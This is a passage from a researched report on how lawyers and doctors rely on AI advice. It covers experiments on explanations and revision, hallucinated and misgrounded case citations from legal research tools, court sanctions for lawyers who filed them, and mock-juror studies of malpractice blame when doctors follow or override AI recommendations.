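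In the revision task, weaker memos tended to improve and some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz speculates that Gemini shifted the wording slightly and made it less precise, and that the students missed the resulting ambiguities because they were tired and short of time and already knew what they meant.

An invented example shows how smoother wording could make a draft less precise. A student writes, "A buyer who actually knew of the restriction is probably bound by it." The revised version reads, "Buyers with notice of a restriction are generally bound by it." The revision is smoother and sounds more like a rule of law, but "notice" can include things a buyer should have found out, so the sentence now covers buyers whom the student had left out. Changing "probably" to "generally" also replaces doubt about the rule with the suggestion that it is settled and has a few exceptions. Smoother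 wording is more likely to improve a vague draft, which has less precision to lose.

The experiment can't confirm this account because it had no group that revised by hand, which would have shown how much of the decline was due to Gemini. Tired students might have damaged good drafts without AI. Luck in the grading could also have contributed, since the highest-scoring drafts would tend to score lower if graded again unchanged, and the weakest would tend to score higher. Schwarcz adds that o1-preview and Vincent had helped strong students as well as weak ones, so any harm may be specific to late, hurried revision.

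### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Neither trial varied the reasons that students saw. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasons shown to participants, using logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The 80 participants were university students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, not law students. Each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

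The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of four formats. "Recovery" in the table means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the right one.

| Format | Agreement when AI right | Recovery when AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
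| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped the LSAT group whether its answer was right or wrong. By contrast, the accuracy of the medical students in Wuhan fell when an explanation came with wrong advice. The LSAT group still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The gain in recovery is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Recovery succeeded in 38 of 80 decisions, compared with 22 of 80. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 5 to 35 percentage points, but each student made four of them, and only four questions had wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

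The explanations may have helped because they covered all four options. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each, and the researchers showed its output unedited, so a student who doubted the model's choice could also read about the right option. In contrast, the misleading explanations in the medical experiment supported a single wrong answer. The radiologists' ranked lists covered several diagnoses but sometimes left out the correct one.

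Explanations did not help on the paper's other task, puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Among 100 similar students, those who saw explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any format, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between formats were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and the groups saw advice from different models on separately chosen puzzles.

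A smaller experiment with 27 students measured the effect of the explanation separately, because each student saw the AI's answer first. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation or heat map.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones, where the reader has to translate the words into shapes. Explanations of verbal problems can also be easy to check. Suppose a question states that every tenant who signed the new lease got a discount, and that Ana got a discount. If an explanation concludes that Ana signed the lease, the reader can reject it by rereading those two statements, because tenants who didn't sign may also have got discounts.

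An explanation that helps on the LSAT may be much less useful in legal research, where much of the evidence is outside the answer and checking can take half an hour. An answer may give only the name of a case and a sentence about what the court decided. The lawyer has to open the case, separate the ruling from the facts and the parties' arguments, and make sure that no later court has overturned it.

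### Real cases cited for the wrong rule

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a retrieval-based tool, cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the US Supreme Court held. The case concerned how much a fraudster owes a bank. The law subtracts any part of the bank's property that the bank has got back, and the Court held that this property is the money lent, not the collateral for the loan. The tool's answer was that receiving the collateral counts as a return of part of the money. A lawyer who checked only that the case exists would have missed the error.

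Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected this and other examples by putting 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and GPT-4. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or misgrounded, and they call an answer misgrounded only if it is otherwise correct. An example is a true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to a case about police questioning. Under these definitions the *Robers* answer therefore counts as false, although it is also misgrounded in the broader sense given in the first section.

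A lawyer who only glanced at the source could miss some errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. That opinion does describe the law, so a lawyer who searched it for "camping" would find apparent support, but the court struck the law down in the same case. As in the earlier doxycycline example, the cited text matches the topic and even the wording of the answer, and the reader has to look elsewhere to find the error.

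Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* gives GPT-4's rate as 43%. Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced hallucinations without eliminating them. Some questions were difficult ones about disagreements between courts and overturned cases, so rates in everyday use may have been lower, but errors were also common on general research questions.

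Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer contains more claims that could be false and takes a lawyer more time to check. A fuller rationale can therefore make errors more likely and harder to find.

### Later tests

Magesh and colleagues tested the products between March and May 2024, so their rates describe an early generation of these tools. LLRX reports that the evaluation company Vals AI tested tools available in July 2025. Three legal products, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. The products and questions differed from those in the 2024 test, so these scores can't show how much Lexis or Westlaw had improved.

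Because the lawyers scored lower than the tools, overriding the tools whenever they disagreed would have made the answers worse on average. To oversee the tools effectively, the lawyers would have needed to recognise when they disagreed because the tool was wrong, and testing the tool's accuracy alone doesn't measure that ability.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested consumer chatbots on 60 disputes under Indian contract law, adapted from real cases by removing names, dates and places. The chatbots had to give a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. All three did relatively badly on ten cases about recent changes in the law, of which ChatGPT got seven right. The prompt told them to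 answer like a Supreme Court judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence. These rates for consumer chatbots don't carry over to specialist research tools such as Westlaw.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked citations. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Encountering fabrications may have taught students to check, but students who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

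### The missing trial with practising lawyers

None of these studies gave practising lawyers the same advice with and without written reasons. The closest evidence is on highlighting, from an earlier study described in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that carried most weight in the model cut their checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they said it increased their trust in the summaries. Faster checking is an improvement only if people still find the errors, and a study of two people is too small to establish that.

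Nielsen and colleagues tested summaries and highlighting on 206 law students. Highlighting alone made the students about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, while a one-sentence summary made no difference. Giving students both saved less time than highlighting alone. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier randomised study by the same group, added highlighting to a summary as an explanation and found no effect on how participants divided their time. Highlights only point to words in the document, so these results provide little evidence about written arguments that could themselves be wrong.

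Cost is one reason for the gap. Schwarcz estimates that running an experiment like his with experienced lawyers would take about 100 of them for three hours each, and he has not found the money. He expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI because they are better at judging legal work, but has not been able to test this.

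## Court filings with invented or misdescribed authorities, and who was sanctioned

Court records provide some evidence about practising lawyers, whom the experiments mostly left out, but they cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them little access to federal decisions. Their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted apparent copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

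Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases involving invented or misdescribed authorities. In one ruling it summarises, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to every judge they had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

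### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 sanctions order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained that judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the moment of signing. An honest belief that the citations were real is therefore no defence.

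The rule doesn't punish lawyers merely for being wrong about the law. A lawyer who reads a case and argues for a strained interpretation has made an inquiry. Citing an invented case proves the violation by itself, because nobody can have read a case that doesn't exist. When a brief misdescribes a real case, the judge has to read that case and decide whether the description is careless or just optimistic.

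Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, but they must ordinarily find bad faith to use it. The Mississippi order treats unverified reliance on AI as enough to support that finding. It also quotes the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which wrote in a February 2026 decision that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

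A persuasive draft is no excuse under either power, even though good written reasons can lead people to accept wrong answers.

### Real cases and invented quotations from a specialist tool

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris, who had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking offences in Kentucky, appealed to the Sixth Circuit against the longer sentence he received for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a member of staff upload documents to CoCounsel, a legal AI product on Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

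The brief contained three quotations that appear nowhere in the sources it cited. One accompanied a claim that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a similar sentence increase, when it had upheld the increase. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* for a quotation that there was "no evidence" the defendant had directed anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded being a director and supervisor, and the court had ruled on a narrow question of how to count participants.

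All three quotations cited real authorities, so software that only checks whether a source exists would not have flagged them. The quotations were fabricated, and the descriptions of the two cases were misgrounded. Howe had spent six hours on the draft but had not adequately checked it against the sources. Opening *Washington* would have exposed one of the errors, because the brief cited page 985 and the court had upheld the increase on the two pages before it.

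The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It took into account that Howe had admitted the errors promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The judges said that buying the tool from a trusted company was no excuse, and cited tests by Magesh and colleagues that had found frequent errors in such products.

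The opinion also cites Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in 2024, for the point that the risks of relying reflexively on AI are well documented. Lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tool they use. The judges list other steps that may be relevant, including adopting firm-wide policies, protecting confidential information and considering whether to tell clients about the use of AI.

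### A correction that made the errors harder to see

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs' lawyer used AI to revise a brief. In January 2026, the defendants' lawyers pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal propositions in it, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026) found that the corrected version kept false statements of law without the quotation marks that had been around them.

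The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who run companies almost always have financial stakes aligned with those companies. *Perconti* contains no such principle. It concerns someone who used a company's money for personal benefit. The correction turned a fabrication into misgrounding, so a reader can no longer expose the error by searching the opinion for the quoted words and has to read enough of the case to know that the idea is missing.

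The plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and supported the argument, and complained that the other side should have raised the errors privately first. Vice Chancellor Lori Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. The signer still had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry, even though a paralegal had reviewed the brief.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the signer, Richard Rollo, chaired the AI subcommittee at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying them himself. Will, the judge, ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but saw no point in ordering more AI training, because Rollo had already taken several courses and led the firm's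 own.

Like the trained physicians in Lahore, Rollo knew that AI could be wrong but did not catch the particular errors. One lawyer's case can't show whether the training reduced such mistakes across the firm.

### An emergency motion that passed a large firm's review

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent US law firms, filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that does not exist. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

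Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April, described in Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). According to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm had comprehensive policies and training on AI. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process failed to detect the mistakes.

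The firm then reviewed its other filings in the matter and found no further errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). If the second review was thorough, the firm could find such errors when it knew to look for them. The urgency of the original motion may have made the first review less careful, but that is a guess.

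Such cases give little evidence of how often review by colleagues succeeds, because nobody outside a firm learns about the invented citations that its reviewers remove before filing.

### Invented cases on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its filings and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who also signed them. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used an AI research tool and cited four invented cases in two documents. Kathleen Wilson, for the plaintiff, used a drafting program called First Drafts and cited two invented cases. Neither lawyer had checked that the cases existed.

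The local lawyers had not read the filings that bore their electronic signatures and didn't know that AI was involved. All four lawyers first learned of the invented cases in their own filings from the judge, who had tried to look up the cases. Apparently, neither side had checked the other's citations either.

Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. Currier quotes an ABA Journal report that the judge fined Wilson $3,500, Williams $2,500 and the two local lawyers $1,000 each. Wilson and Williams are barred from appearing in the district for two years.

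Wilson had told the court in January that she didn't know AI could invent cases, but Aycock didn't believe her. In March, Wilson also cited invented cases and statutes in two filings in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, and that court sanctioned her too. The Indian law students who had encountered more fabrications also checked citations more, but Wilson's case shows that encountering the problem, even in front of a judge, doesn't guarantee better checking.

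### How judges divide the blame

Everyone who signs a filing is responsible for it, but the lawyers who prepared it usually receive heavier penalties than local counsel. Judges in Philadelphia and Delaware made a similar distinction in 2026.

| Court | Out-of-state or other lawyers | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Mississippi, June | $3,500 and $2,500, removed from the case, two-year bar | $1,000 each, removed from the case |
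| Philadelphia, January | $4,000 | No fine, but had to circulate the ruling |
| Delaware federal court, November | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | No sanction |

Judge Aycock reasoned that the drafters had chosen to rely on AI without checking it, while the local lawyers had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. Our Tupelo's *Federal judge removes attorneys from Mississippi case for irresponsible AI use* reports that the judge still called the case a warning against "serving as a rubberstamp". One local lawyer, Mark McClinton, did not use AI and had no policy on it, according to the order as quoted in *Nonexistent case citations on both sides rubberstamping by local counsel*, but avoiding AI does not protect a lawyer who signs a colleague's work without reading it.

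Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) attributes the eight fake citations in the Philadelphia case to a leading legal research tool. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined the New York lawyer who drafted the motion and ordered both lawyers to send the ruling and their updated AI policies to professional organisations.

The two lawyers differed in their responses as well as their roles. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) says that one blamed the schedule and fired a law clerk, while the other took responsibility and completed a course on the ethical use of AI. The judge took this into account. In the Delaware federal case, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer accepted responsibility despite having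 received the filing at the last minute. These cases therefore can't show how much leniency came from the local lawyer's smaller role and how much from accepting responsibility.

Candour has also mattered in other cases. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who filed invented quotations, then blamed the mistaken filing of a draft and did not mention AI. The department's internal investigators found that the lawyer had knowingly and intentionally violated the duty of candour by giving this explanation.

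Supervising lawyers cannot delegate their responsibility for checking filings. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit faulted Howe for leaving the AI draft to "staff" instead of having a lawyer supervise it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes another case in which the court said that lawyers must read the cases they cite and review subordinates' work before filing. That court ordered both the lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's costs of finding the fabrications and seeking sanctions.

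Firms are often responsible by default for their lawyers' violations. Delaware's version of Rule 11, for example, requires judges to hold a firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. In *Leiske*, Will decided that Richards, Layton & Finger's safeguards counted as exceptional circumstances. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

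A good argument for this decision is that firms have more reason to adopt policies if doing so can protect them. But the lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee had not followed the policy. If a written policy and training records are enough to excuse a firm, it has less reason to check whether its lawyers follow the policy.

Two fee decisions give opposing lawyers, who are often the first to read a filing closely, a reason to check its citations. In a federal case in California, Barago reports, the court awarded fees to a lawyer who had found defective citations in an opponent's motion. In *Noland*, a California state appeal, nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to the opinion reproduced by APTA (2025). The court refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, and Xira notes that it appeared to fault them for not noticing the fabrications.

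Penalties for similar conduct still vary widely. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence" after finding false citations. A dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent AI cases.

### Witness statements and court orders

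AI can also distort evidence, which can't be looked up the way a case citation can. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement and the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The force removed the officer from frontline duty.

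A judge can check a citation against the published judgment, but usually has no independent record of what a victim felt. If a model convincingly exaggerates the harm in a victim's statement, only the victim or someone with the transcript is likely to notice.

Lawyers can also pick up false authorities without using a legal AI product. In November 2026, two English High Court judges called a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing a nonexistent case "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

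In a Georgia divorce, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that appeared to rely on fake citations generated by AI. An appeals court later vacated it. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes this as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. Overworked judges commonly ask lawyers to draft orders, so a false authority that nobody checks can become part of a decision.

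Rule 11 covers what lawyers and parties submit, so judges' rulings need separate rules. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority in a ruling, if the authority was material. Brinsa notes that the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions, the kind of error that remained after the correction in *Leiske*.

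### What it costs the client

Farris's appeal had to start again with a new lawyer and new briefs, although the client had done nothing wrong. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a class action in which a lawyer who cited fabricated cases had to pay only $250. But the judge also found the lawyer inadequate to represent the class, which delayed the settlement for all its members.

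Courts have penalized some clients more directly. In *Ader*, the court ordered both the defendants and their lawyer to compensate the other side for the delay, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A New York judge went further and imposed sanctions that ended the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

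A fine paid to the court does not compensate the client. The client may have to sue for malpractice to recover a loss, and generally has to prove that the lawyer's mistake made the result worse, which can be hard. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute despite the false authorities, so any loss would be limited to delay and expense. If Farris loses with proper briefs, it will be difficult to argue that the original briefs affected the outcome. A client whose case ended because of the lawyer's citations has a clearer complaint, but would still have to show that the case had value.

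### What the case database counts

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

A filing enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a court discusses it and finds or implies that a party relied on material invented by AI, and the decision is accessible. In October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026), partly because US court records are easy to find.

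Invented cases are more likely to meet these conditions than misdescribed real ones. A judge can establish within minutes that a case doesn't exist, and a detailed citation to a nonexistent case is now a familiar sign of AI use. A misdescribed real case takes longer to detect and looks like ordinary careless or aggressive advocacy. The database does include such errors. For example, Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases alongside the invented ones. But in *Farris*, where all the suspect citations were to real authorities, the judges first suspected AI because of the file name. With a different file name, they might have taken longer to suspect it.

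Uneven detection could distort the totals. Suppose 200 filings cite an invented case and 1,000 misdescribe a real one. If courts identify half of the first group and 2% of the second, the database would contain 100 filings with invented cases and 20 with misdescriptions. Invented cases would appear five times as common as misdescriptions, although they are actually one-fifth as common.

Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The fourth quarter had 117 cases when Robert's article appeared on 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter.

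Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, but the fourth quarter had only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. The counts for recent quarters will therefore rise, and the current quarter's count is the most incomplete.

There is still some reason to think lawyers are making fewer obvious errors per document drafted with AI. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of civil complaints, which estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints showing signs of AI assistance in Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the detection method, and one county may not be typical. But if AI use has grown similarly elsewhere, a stable or falling number of recorded cases implies a much lower rate of these errors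 per document.

The decline is less informative about subtler mistakes. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Charlotin tells Robert that, all things considered, there aren't that many cases. That may be true of invented citations, but the database can't support the same conclusion about legal reasoning that misuses real ones.

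Some harmful errors are unlikely to produce a sanction. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or unnecessarily conceded points. A citation check would not catch these errors, and the opposing lawyer would have no reason to object to an unnecessary concession. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would catch the mistake, and if that lawyer misses it, the client may never find out.

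## Who is blamed when a doctor follows or overrides AI advice

A doctor who accepts a badly reasoned AI answer generally owes the patient compensation only if the decision was careless and caused harm, whereas a court can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case even if the citation harmed nobody.

According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a patient who wants to win a malpractice claim must prove that the doctor owed them care (duty), that the doctor fell below the expected standard (breach), and that this failure caused an injury (causation and loss). AI advice mostly affects the arguments about breach and causation.

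To decide whether a doctor breached their duty, an English court considers whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*. This is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A later case, Bolitho, added that the professionals' opinion must be logically defensible. In the United States, lay juries usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves. In all three countries, a bad outcome doesn't prove carelessness, because the standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. Those circumstances now include the AI's advice and what the doctor knew about its reliability.

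### One patient and four outcomes

In an invented example, a 60-year-old man tells his doctor about a week of back pain, numbness in his groin and trouble passing urine. Together, these symptoms suggest that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. He needs an emergency scan because a delay could leave him permanently incontinent. The doctor describes the case to a language model, which gives a recommendation with reasons.

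| Model's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: emergency scan | The man has surgery in time | The man goes home and becomes incontinent |
| Wrong: rest and painkillers | The man goes home and becomes incontinent | The man has surgery in time |

The two harmful outcomes involve the same medical mistake, but the arguments in court would differ. If the doctor overrode the right advice, the man's lawyer would point to an ignored warning. If the doctor followed the wrong advice, the defence would argue that trusting the model was reasonable.

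According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong AI output can argue that there was no breach and that the claim therefore fails. That defence is weak here, because doctors learn early in their training that these symptoms together are an emergency. It would be stronger for a rare drug interaction that few doctors know about.

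The man must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor's carelessness caused his incontinence. Suppose emergency surgery would have preserved bladder control in 40% of patients who had reached his condition. He would probably have become incontinent anyway, so an English court would normally reject his claim for the incontinence even if the doctor was careless. If the figure were 60%, he could win.

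Causation is harder to prove when the complaint is that the doctor misused a model or never consulted one. The patient then has to show what output proper use would have produced, and Clyde & Co warn that this output may be difficult to replicate. It is especially difficult with language models because rewording a question can change the diagnosis, as the newborn's case in the first section showed, and the developer may have withdrawn the relevant version before the trial.

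### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

The most direct evidence on blame comes from experiments with mock jurors on AI that reads scans. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led one with more than 1,300 participants, which *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that missing an abnormality the AI detected could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

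Mock jurors were also less likely to find radiologists liable when the radiologists had agreed with the AI, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Learning the AI's error rates made the jurors more lenient. If an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding and 50 of them are clear, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is overruling a warning that is wrong half the time. Jurors who know only that the dismissed flag was right may find the decision reckless.

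In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group then tested whether the order of work affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

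Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

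The double reading is a human-first procedure. It may have reduced blame because the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, or because two readings sounded more careful than one. To separate these explanations, a study would need a third group in which the radiologist read the scan twice, with the AI's result both times.

The radiologist made the same error in both versions, so the procedure reduced blame without improving care. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, committing to an answer first made no clear difference to final accuracy either. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect itself in court may therefore do little for its patients. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that reading twice takes longer. The experiment covered only cases where the AI was right, so it can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who read a scan correctly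 alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

### Doctors who followed or rejected treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults.

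The patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. In every version, the doctor's choice harms Ella. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table below groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

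| Doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The paper prints the physicians' third figure as 60.07, presumably a slip for 6.07.

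Among US adults, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whether or not the AI had advised it. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose lost both advantages. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor had to give up one of them, so accepting and rejecting the advice earned similar ratings. Jurors were therefore still giving weight to the AI in those cases, although Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting its advice.

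These results count against some legal scholars' fear that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI recommendations, at least where American juries are concerned. German physicians also rated doctors higher for following the AI, but their ratings did not clearly differ by whether the dose was standard (*p* = 0.23). The ratings therefore fit a simple preference for following the AI about as well as they fit the paper's conclusion that physicians considered both factors.

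All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. The ratings can't show how many doctors would lose in court. Real jurors also deliberate together after hearing experts argue.

These experiments show how people judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI's flag or recommended dose. None of them varied the AI's written reasons, so they don't show whether a persuasive rationale would make that disagreement look worse.

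### How blame could encourage over-reliance

If jurors punish doctors more for overriding right advice than for following wrong advice, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow advice that is probably wrong. Suppose the doctor thinks the AI has a chance *q* of being right, and that either kind of mistake would do the same harm. Let *F* be the chance of losing in court after following wrong advice, and *O* the chance after overriding right advice. The legal risk of following is (1 − *q*)*F* and the risk of overriding is *qO*. Following is legally safer when

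*q* > *F* / (*F* + *O*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a doctor has a 50% chance of losing in court after following wrong AI advice (*F*) and a 75% chance after overriding correct advice (*O*). Following the AI is then legally safer whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being right. If the doctor gives it a 45% chance, they should override it for the patient's sake, but following it carries a 27.5% risk of losing in court, compared with about 34% for overriding it. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates could lower *O* and so reduce the incentive to follow advice that is probably wrong.

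The calculations leave out how often patients sue, and most doctors don't choose treatments by working out their legal risk. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice norms may instead influence doctors through hospital policies and insurers.

### A saved rationale as evidence

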